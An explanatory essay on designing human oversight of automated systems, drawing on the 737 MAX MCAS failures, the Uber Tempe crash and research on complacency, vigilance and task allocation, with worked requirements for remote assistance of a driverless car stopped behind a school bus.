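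Boeing's design was one of several causes. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* describes the NTSB's objection that the Ethiopian investigators had blamed MCAS alone, when the crew's management of the flight and the airline's preparation had also contributed. This criticism is reasonable, but it does not justify Boeing's assumptions. A safety analysis has to hold for the pilots who will actually fly the aircraft. If it holds only for well-prepared pilots, the manufacturer has to specify the preparation they need.

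The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. When manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to a fault immediately and correctly, the FAA should require them to consider every alert the fault can set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The FAA should also develop methods for testing such assumptions and then require their use, set standards for cockpit tools that show the crew which action comes first, and pass the warning on to foreign regulators. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

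Four seconds is also far less than the 10 minutes that people in a crisis can take to observe, understand and act correctly, as Johnsen and Park (2025) report in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*. The time people need depends on the emergency, so designers have to measure it for each one.

### Ways of dividing the work

Before specifying a response, designers have to decide which tasks the person will have. The best-known aid is the list that Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reproduce it:

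| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
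| Exercising judgement | |

Much of the left-hand column is out of date. Dickerson and colleagues note that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. But even an updated version would compare people and machines one task at a time, although a person who could do each of six tasks may be unable to do all six at once. It would show who is better at a task but not whether the better one is good enough, which the designer needs to know. It would also describe an alert person, although a supervisor may have been idle for hours.

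The list also has only two columns, which leaves no place for natural forces such as gravity. These forces can do part of the safety work in new reactors, as in the AP1000. Under a rule the NRC proposed in 2024, applicants would include them in the allocation. Dickerson and colleagues note that a valve left closed after maintenance can still stop cooling that relies on these forces.

Many designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, a habit Bainbridge criticised. It persists partly because it doesn't require designers to decide what the human role should be. With MCAS, pilots were left to counteract the system when it malfunctioned.

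Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer division in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split any task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. Here is how MCAS looks in this scheme:

| Stage | What it involves | In MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensing and recording | Automatic, from one sensor |
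| Analysing information | Working out what it means | Automatic, with no message to the crew |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing what to do | Automatic |
| Implementing the action | Doing it | Automatic, but pilots could reverse it or cut the power |

The designer picks a level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, skill and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer next considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong action would be. If this evaluation reveals problems, the designer changes the levels and repeats it.

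The scheme helps designers see alternatives. Boeing could have fully automated the first two stages and told pilots that the sensors disagreed. The aircraft was supposed to have an alert for this, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it did not work on the vast majority of the fleet. The four stages do not cover whether one person can manage all the stages left to them in the time available.

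Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at Georgia Tech, addressed this in a 2014 review. They set five requirements for a sound allocation, in which an "agent" can be a person or a machine:

1. Each agent can perform every function it has.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together, including the work of coordinating with the others.
3. The agents can coordinate with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
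4. The allocation suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. The designers chose the allocation deliberately.

The second requirement matters because every division of work creates new work. If a car does the driving and a distant assistant interprets odd scenes, somebody has to describe the scene, check that the message arrived and notice if it is out of date. The fourth requirement is hard to check on paper, and Feigh and Pritchett note that many problems show up only in detailed simulation or real operations. Boeing's allocation arguably met the first requirement, since a pilot who knew what was happening could stop MCAS. It failed the second on both fatal flights, when the crews had to stop MCAS while dealing with false speed readings and a shaking control column.

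### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed a way to work through such dependencies in *Coactive Design* (2014). They ask who could do each task and also who could help, because a machine that can do a task alone may still do it better with support. The analysis has five steps:

1. Break the job into tasks, and list the abilities that each one needs.
2. Rate each possible performer. It may be able to do the task alone, do it less than fully reliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all.
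3. Rate everyone else as a helper. Their help may be essential, improve reliability, improve efficiency or be impossible.
4. Compare the possible combinations of performer and helper.
5. For each combination worth supporting, write down what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Take a driverless car approaching a yellow bus that has stopped ahead, with low sun washing out its lamps. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. The car cannot tell whether this bus is loading, so it asks a remote assistant, an arrangement that has gone wrong on a real street. This table gives plausible ratings with the car as performer:

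| Task | The car alone | Help from an assistant | What the help requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a large stopped vehicle | Reliable | Not needed | Nothing |
| Tell whether a school bus is loading | Not fully reliable | Could improve reliability | The assistant can observe the lamps, stop arm, door and people nearby |
| Stop and wait | Reliable | Too slow to help | The assistant can predict that the car will stay put |
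| Decide when to go | Depends on knowing what the bus is doing | Could improve reliability | The assistant can direct the car to keep waiting, and the car can tell whether anyone is answering |
| Avoid a child who runs out | Reliable at low speed | Too slow to help | The car can reject advice to go |

The table shows that the assistant's help is useful for two of the five tasks and that the car must do the other three alone. It also shows that observation has to work in both directions, since a car that cannot detect whether anyone has opened its request may keep waiting when nobody is responding.

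Johnson's team used the method to design how operators worked with a humanoid robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition, and came second in the 2015 final. That is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much was due to the method rather than the team's other strengths. The ratings are also only the designers' opinions, and a rating of "could improve reliability" would be wrong in this case if the assistant saw only the same washed-out picture.

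### The person as a controller in STPA

Another method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. It treats accidents as failures of control, including accidents in which nothing breaks, such as when lift doors work as specified but close on a passenger. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they work out how it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons why a person or piece of software would give an unsafe command.

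People appear in the diagram as controllers, alongside the software. Every controller needs a process model, which represents the system's state and how the system behaves. It also needs feedback to keep that model correct and enough time to act on it. The Lion Air crew's process model did not include MCAS because nobody had told them about it, much of their feedback pointed to a fault in the speed readings, and they had only a few seconds between one MCAS push and the next.

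STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the assistant's advice that the car may go, they are:

| How the advice could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it when the car needs it | The bus is parked and empty, and the car blocks an ambulance |
| The assistant gives it when it is dangerous | Children are crossing |
| The assistant gives it too early or too late | The road was clear in the picture, but a child has stepped out since |
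| It stays in force too long or ends too soon | The car applies the answer to the next bus as well |

For the second row, the analysts then ask why a sensible assistant would tell the car to go. The picture may have been a still taken while a flashing lamp was off. The assistant may have mistaken the bus for an ordinary coach, or believed that the car had already checked for a stop arm. Each reason suggests a different requirement, so identifying these reasons is more useful than recording "assistant error" as the cause.

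*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored trial in which experts from five aviation bodies learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The experts found flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and most thought STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

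The second finding is weaker than the first, because by then the experts knew what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX. The evaluation relies heavily on surveys, and its lead author helped write the STPA handbook. Its stated limits include few participants and no full certification project. Teams using STPA typically need a leader with years of experience. STPA does not supply probabilities, so designers still have to measure how often a supervisor notices a problem and responds correctly.

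### Requirements for the school bus

The two analyses are enough to write requirements for the assistant and the car together. All the numbers here are invented, and a company would have to set its own by testing.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | When the car detects a stopped or slowing vehicle that may be a school bus, and cannot establish that it is not loading, the car shall stop before reaching it and request assistance. |
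| What the car does meanwhile | The car shall wait at least 10 metres from the bus, and not on a junction or railway crossing. It shall keep waiting if the connection fails. It may move aside for an emergency vehicle, but shall not pass the bus. |
| Information shown | The car shall send live video of the bus's lamps, stop arm and door and of both sides of the road, together with the previous 10 seconds and the age of the picture. It shall state what it is unsure of, but not its own guess. |
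| Response time | One named assistant shall open the request within 10 seconds and answer within a further 30. After 60 seconds without an answer, the request shall pass to the shift supervisor. |
| Permitted answers | "Loading", "not loading" or "cannot tell". The car shall treat "cannot tell" as "loading". |
| Advice the car must refuse | The car shall refuse "not loading" if it detects a flashing red lamp, an extended stop arm or a person on the road near the bus, or if the answer rests on a picture more than three seconds old. |
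| Responsibility | The assistant is responsible for describing the scene correctly, and the shift supervisor for requests that nobody has answered or that the car has refused. The company is responsible for the car's movements, including any that follow a wrong answer. |

The trigger depends on how much doubt is acceptable. Let p be the chance that the bus is loading, W the harm from a needless wait, and C the average harm from passing a loading bus. Stopping is better when pC is greater than W, or p > W/C. If C is 10,000 times W, the car should stop unless it is more than 99.99% sure that the bus is not loading. The car will often stop needlessly beside parked buses, so the company needs enough assistants to handle those stops.

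Boeing's design was safe only if the pilots responded within four seconds. Here, a late response holds up traffic, but the car stays where it is and the children can still cross. When designers can make it safe for the system to wait, they no longer have to prove that a person will respond quickly.

In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps control of its own driving and can refuse the human assistant's advice, but only in the cautious direction. The assistant can always make the car wait, but cannot make it pass a stop arm that it has detected. This occasionally causes a deadlock, when the car mistakes something on a parked bus for a stop arm and nobody can override the detection. The shift supervisor would then have to reroute the car or send someone to fetch it.

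The car's ability to refuse a wrong answer from the assistant gives limited protection, because the car requests help when its view is poor. If glare hides the school bus's stop arm from both the car and the assistant, the car has no basis for refusing. The requirements could reduce this dependence on a clear view by adding a source that glare does not affect, such as the school's timetable or a radio signal from the bus.

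### Checking the requirements for gaps

Designers tend to leave the same things out. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories and 21 subcategories. Of a further 448 requirements from 19 other sources, 412 fitted an existing subcategory.

The second collection had 64 requirements about interface design and 78 about the machine's general capabilities. For what happens when normal operation breaks down, it had very few:

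| Subject | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a failure | 11 | 1 |
| Starting or restarting the system | 4 | 3 |
| Overriding or shutting it down | 11 | 4 |
| Warning that a decision aid has reached its limits | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 (8%) | 8 (2%) |

Counts are only a rough guide, since a system may need only one good requirement for an override. The collections also came from published documents, and companies may have better specifications that they don't publish. Even so, it is striking that only one of the 448 requirements covers failure recovery. Mavridou and colleagues advise stating who stabilises the system after a failure, who diagnoses it and who decides what to do next.

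The taxonomy can serve as a checklist for the school bus requirements. They cover situations the car cannot assess reliably and the loss of its connection, but they don't specify who may let the car drive again if its uncertainty turns out to come from a faulty camera. They also don't require monitoring of how well the assistants perform. The five specialists whom Mavridou's team interviewed all thought such monitoring essential, though they warned that it is much harder to measure what people understand than what they physically do. The company could start by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' work.

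A checklist can reveal a missing requirement, but not whether the ones already there will work. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for such failures while the design is still on paper. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
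3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

The list includes questions about the machine's output, such as whether it changes a lot when the input changes a little and whether it remains reliable at the edge of the operating domain. Other questions ask whether the person might ignore the output or rely on it for something the designers never intended.

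In an invented example, software advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Larwood and colleagues find that its recommendation might keep changing or take too long to understand. Either problem could lead busy controllers to ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it.

The same questions expose a weakness in the school bus design. The car's estimate may flip back and forth as the lamps flash, making the car repeatedly send and withdraw a request. The car should keep a request open until someone answers. The questions about people point to a 'slower' problem, since an assistant who has seen 200 parked buses may start answering "not loading" out of habit. Larwood's team suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the advice they accept, which could catch this habit.

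The method takes little enough effort that a team could try it before building anything. But the example is only an illustration, and Larwood and colleagues have not compared their results with failures in a working system.

### Naming the person who checks

When several people see the same request, each may assume that another will deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening too. Supervisors will probably also check less when they share the job, which is why the school bus requirements give each request to one named assistant.

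Mavridou and colleagues note that doubt about who is in charge of a shared task contributes to coordination failures and safety incidents. Naming one person removes that doubt, but that person may still lack the time or authority to do the job.

The FAA authorised some Boeing employees to assess designs on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the employee did not report them to the FAA. A requirement that assigns a person to check a design should therefore also give that person the power to stop the work and someone outside the project to report to.

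## Keeping the supervisor able to notice and act

A supervisor with the authority to stop a machine still has to notice when to stop it. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, argues that this gets harder as machines improve, a problem she calls the automation conundrum. The more reliable and robust the automation is, the less its supervisors know about what it is doing, and the worse they are at taking over.

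Endsley's slides report that Waymo's test cars in California drove 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. A disengagement is a moment when the automatic driving stops and a person takes over. At 30 miles per hour, the 2017 figure means about 187 hours between disengagements, or more than four working weeks. Endsley compares it with 491,641 miles per crash for human drivers and concludes that the cars still needed an alert person. The comparison is rough, because few disengagements would have ended in a crash, and Waymo's cars have improved enormously since. But the 2017 cars still failed often enough to need supervision, and those failures were too rare to hold a supervisor's attention.

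### Endsley's oversight model

Her model of human oversight traces how a design affects the person's ability to intervene. Take an invented example, a ferry that steers itself while a supervisor watches from the shore:

1. **Design.** Engineers decide how much of the work the ferry does, how wide a range of conditions it can handle, and what the supervisor's screen shows.
2. **Trust.** After months without trouble, the supervisor trusts the ferry. Trust also depends on how predictable the ferry is, how recently it failed, and how confident the supervisor is of doing the job by hand.
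3. **Attention.** The more the supervisor trusts the ferry, the more attention goes to other work, such as answering emails or watching a second ferry.
4. **Engagement and workload.** Someone who only watches takes in information passively and remembers less of it than someone who makes decisions. Too much work also leaves little time to look at the ferry.
5. **Situation awareness.** Attention, engagement, workload and the screen together determine whether the supervisor knows what the ferry is doing and what it will do next.
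6. **Intervention.** If the ferry mistakes a row of moored boats for open water, a supervisor with poor situation awareness notices late and then needs time to work out what is happening.

Endsley wants supervisors to adjust their trust to the situation, not simply to trust the machine less, since someone who distrusts a good machine will keep interfering with it. A supervisor should be able to tell whether the ferry is working, whether its data are good, whether it is within its operating domain and whether its actions will achieve the goal.

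The model is useful for finding where a design might go wrong, but it has no equations, so designers can't use it to predict how much a tenfold gain in reliability will reduce the supervisor's attention.

### Watching for things that rarely happen

Research on sustained attention began in the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force was worried about its radar operators. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Shorter spells, breaks and feedback all helped people stay accurate.

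Watching is hard work, so boredom may not be the only reason supervisors miss things. In one simulator experiment, people who monitored a partly automated car for 40 minutes missed more hazards as the drive went on, and reported high workload and stress. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some earlier studies found an unhealthy level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

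People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

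After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, against 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine missed nearly half the malfunctions, so a machine apparently doesn't have to be very good for people to stop checking it. It may only need to behave consistently. When monitoring was the only task, however, people did it very well whether or not the reliability varied.

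Parasuraman's word for the effect, complacency, may be unfair. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that someone with several tasks ought to look less often at the one that seldom goes wrong, and will then miss some failures even with an ideal strategy. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish that people looked less often than they should have. Not every experiment finds the effect. In 1989, researchers working for the FAA gave people a simulated air traffic display with a computer aid that sometimes failed to detect conflicts, and did not find that the aid made them less alert or less efficient at spotting conflicts themselves.

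Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice does not eliminate it. They also found that people follow wrong advice from a machine even when trainers have warned them. The lapses in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that the effect carries over to people overseeing AI agents.

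A more reliable machine can make the whole system safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of errors. Leaving aside unneeded interventions, the harm rate with a supervisor is f(1 − dr), where f is the rate of dangerous machine errors and dr is the share the supervisor handles. If engineers cut f to a tenth, the harm rate is only f/10 even if the supervisor misses everything. Safety can get worse only if the supervisor previously missed fewer than one error in ten. In Wolfe's figures, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but fewer in total: an average of 3.5 in 100 images with 50 targets, and 0.3 in 100 images with one target. The danger arises when engineers measure dr in alert people during a test, then build a safety case that applies it to people who have seen nothing go wrong for a year.

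### The 2014 meta-analysis

Designers can also choose how much of a task to automate. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more of the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out the action, or did more within a stage.

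They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. If no results are tied,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance improves with each increase. All three pairs of degrees have the same order on automation and performance, so τ = 1. If the middle degree gives the best performance and the lowest gives the worst, only two pairs have the same order, so τ = 1/3.

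| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues found that more automation went with better routine work and worse recovery from failure. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared a machine that analyses information with one that selects the action. The average in those experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The team suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, so they advise leaving people some part in the decision if recovery matters.

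The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only six experiments crossed that line, and not all of them measured recovery. Tau also measures how consistent a ranking is, not how much worse people recovered. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Four of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness found no effect, and two found that it improved.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

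In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. They were already sceptical, having subtitled their 2018 *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".

Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting with none. In the first half-hour they tested the plant's pressure-relief system, and one of its valves stuck open. The researchers then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump, which brought the faulty system into use. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

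Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews handled the failure about equally well at every degree, and their workload did not change measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. They have argued elsewhere that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so a finding about one may not apply to the other at all.

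Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system did not, so the crews never had to do without the automation.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important certain readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
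- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off.

Endsley joined the dispute in 2024, mostly on Wickens's side. She agreed with four of the five objections but thought a stuck valve was a fair example of the failures people face. She added that crews would have expected trouble after their first scenario. She also reviewed 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents collected by another researcher, and judged that 58% involved people who had lost track of what the automation was doing. This shows that the problem exists outside laboratories, but like other accident statistics it leaves out the flights on which automation kept pilots better informed.

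Jamieson and Skraaning responded well to the concern about statistical power. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the study's power to 0.94, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. Their defense of their awareness measure was less convincing. They argued that nobody has a properly validated one for this kind of work. The study also still lacks a measure of routine performance.

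The nuclear study is good evidence that the lumberjack effect does not always hold. Staff at the US nuclear regulator have since raised the same doubt about applying laboratory results to process control. But the crews in the study had colleagues to talk to and procedures to carry out, and they faced a fault within the first half-hour rather than after months of waiting. A person alone with a driverless vehicle is in some ways more like the students in the laboratory.

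### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on its second loop of a fixed test route, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Is looking down |
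| 1.2 seconds before | Detects an imminent collision, then delays its response for a second, as designed, in case of a false alarm | Is about to look up |
| 0.2 seconds before | Starts to slow down and sounds an alert | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | | Brakes |

The car kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross its path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

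The police said the operator had been looking down for nearly seven of the previous 22 minutes, and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

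The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing causes. Uber had put two people in each car until a few months before the collision, when it removed the second. That person could have noticed that the first was not watching the road. The remaining operator also had to check messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and mark events for later review, which required looking away from the road. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

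The crash closely follows Endsley's chain, from a repetitive task to a distracted operator who had about a second to understand the scene. It fits the conundrum less well. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions, so a nearly perfect machine did not lull the operator. Long spells without trouble may have been enough to do so, as with the constant routine in the 1993 experiment.

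### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, a team from law, philosophy, psychology and computer science, offer a way to sort out such failures in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions, which resemble those for holding someone morally responsible. Here is how the conditions apply to the Tempe crash:

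| Condition | What the person needs | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Suitable access to the relevant facts about the system and its surroundings | The operator could see the road if she looked, but the car gave no sign of its confusion until it was too late |
| Power to intervene | Enough control over the system and its effects | The brakes and steering worked |
| Self-control | The ability to direct one's own actions | Long, solitary watching made this harder |
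| Fitting intentions | The aim of doing the job properly | If she was watching a programme, she was at times not trying to monitor |

The last two conditions are useful because designers tend to stop after the first two. A better screen will not help someone who is half asleep, and a rested supervisor may still approve everything because the company pays by the case. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two conditions is missing, since bored and indifferent supervisors both look at their phones. Sterz's team based the four conditions on argument rather than experiments and does not say how much of each is enough.

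*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian review, discusses only the first two conditions by name, although it mentions vigilance and motivation as personal traits. Its main conclusion is that oversight requires more than transparency, because a person who understands what the machine is doing also needs the authority and ability to reverse it.

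This advice is sensible, but the review has little evidence behind it. In November 2022, the researchers searched a database they had built for another purpose and kept the papers containing the word "oversight". They found 15, of which two were unavailable and one was irrelevant. Their findings cite only nine of the remaining 12, and several pieces of advice rest on a single paper. One of these papers, on remote ship monitoring, found that experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions when several alarms sounded. The review is a reasonable list of things to try, and the researchers say it is not a systematic review of oversight.

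### Transparent displays

A transparent display shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Pilots and researchers may disagree about how much it should show. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Randall Mumaw argues that the main job of human factors is to convey the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation works as designed and the flight still ends badly.

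The evidence on transparency is fairly encouraging. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without obviously increasing workload. Onnasch's team found no similar benefit in their 18 experiments, though they had too few to rule it out. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have tested transparency in nuclear simulators, have urged their colleagues to be less enthusiastic about it.

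Displays guide a supervisor's attention, but they also take some of it up. According to the U.S. Air Force, one problem with decision aids is that they can slow decisions, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. Even an accurate display can fail to prompt action in time. In 2009, a faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle on a Turkish Airlines 737 to cut engine power too early on the approach to Amsterdam. The pilots' display correctly showed the throttle's mode as "RETARD", but the crew did not act on it until the aircraft had lost too much speed. Nine people died in the crash.

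### Alerts

An alert saves the supervisor from having to watch only if the machine detects the problem in time, which it didn't in Tempe. Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when the machine is very reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, and the detector catches nearly all such faults but raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the supervisor would get about 100 false alarms and one real one, so ignoring an alarm would be right about 99% of the time.

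Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more faults. One of the 12 papers in the Norwegian review warns that over-cautious collision avoidance in cars can make drivers less vigilant. Another found that vibration against the body directed drivers' attention better than sounds or lights did.

People also have to recognise what an alert means, and giving an alert a distinct sound costs almost nothing at the design stage. In 2005, a horn warned the crew of a climbing Helios Airways 737 that the cabin was losing pressure. The same horn also signalled a wrong setting for take-off, and the crew apparently mistook it for the take-off warning. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

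### Active tasks

Giving people part of the work keeps them involved. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. People who shared the work this way responded faster on a separate monitoring task than people whose system did everything. They also tracked more accurately than people who worked entirely by hand, which supports sharing the work rather than abandoning automation.

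Handing a task back to people from time to time also helps them notice the automation's failures. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues returned engine monitoring to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this remedy as well understood from experiments and reproduces its effect in a computer model of human performance.

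Giving some of the work back to people loses part of the automation's routine benefit, since they will make errors in it. The task also has to direct their attention to the right place. Uber's operators had the active task of marking events on the dashboard screen, and it drew their eyes from the road. Remote assistants are easier to help, because a company can mix recorded scenes into their queue, as in the school bus requirements. Airport security staff already see fictional weapons in some of their X-ray images. Each test scene takes up time that a real request might need, so a company would have to hold test scenes back during busy periods.

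### Rotation

Mackworth's results suggest changing the watcher about every half-hour. Having two people alternate would double the staff for each post unless the one not watching can do other useful work nearby.

Rotation also conflicts with the supervisor's need for time to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early to get that time. A supervisor who changes every half-hour might spend most of it catching up. Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a handover can turn out. In 2009 the captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest over the Atlantic. About eight minutes later, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The captain returned within about 100 seconds of the disconnection but never worked out what was happening, and all 228 people aboard died.

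Frequent rotation therefore suits simple monitoring, where a newcomer can understand the scene at a glance. For a complex process, overlapping shifts and longer periods on duty that include active work are probably better. Rotation would also have little effect on the complacency in the 1993 experiment, which appeared after only 20 minutes.

### Practice by hand

The pilots of Flight 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Regular practice addresses such gaps, but pilots may need it more for the thinking involved in flying by hand than for handling the controls. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, even though they rarely used these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position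 and recognising a failed instrument. Practice should therefore include diagnosing problems and making decisions as well as steering.

Letting trainees experience a machine's failures does more to reduce complacency than giving them more hours with a machine that works. Parasuraman and Manzey found that such extra practice does not cure complacency. In a 2008 experiment that Manzey worked on, people who had experienced failures in training checked the machine's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although this did not eliminate complacency.

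Simulators and instructors cost money, and practice takes supervisors off duty. Practising on the real system is cheaper but adds the risks of manual control, which the Kuala Lumpur metro collision showed.

### Monitoring the supervisor

Cameras can detect when someone looks away or falls asleep. They would have caught the operator's inattention in Tempe if anyone had been checking, and Uber introduced real-time monitoring of its operators after the crash. The equipment costs little compared with employing a second person, but supervisors may resent it, and someone has to act on what it detects.

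People also learn how to avoid a monitoring system's warnings. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 drivers used Tesla's partly automated system for a month. They learned how long they had before the car's reminders to pay attention escalated, and the number of escalated warnings fell by 64% between the first week and the last. The drivers responded to the reminders faster, but this did not mean they were paying more attention to the road.

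A supervisor who is watching the road may still fail to act. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, mostly at Volvo, had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, so an eye tracker would have rated them as attentive until impact. Many had expected the car to brake, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits.

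## Planning how tasks move between machine and people when something fails

The 21 drivers who hit the object on Volvo's test track had the skill and authority to avoid it, but many wrongly expected the car to do so.

When a machine or person fails, the system keeps running only if another machine or person has the information, skill, authority and time to take over the task. Designers therefore have to plan in advance how tasks will be reallocated after a failure.

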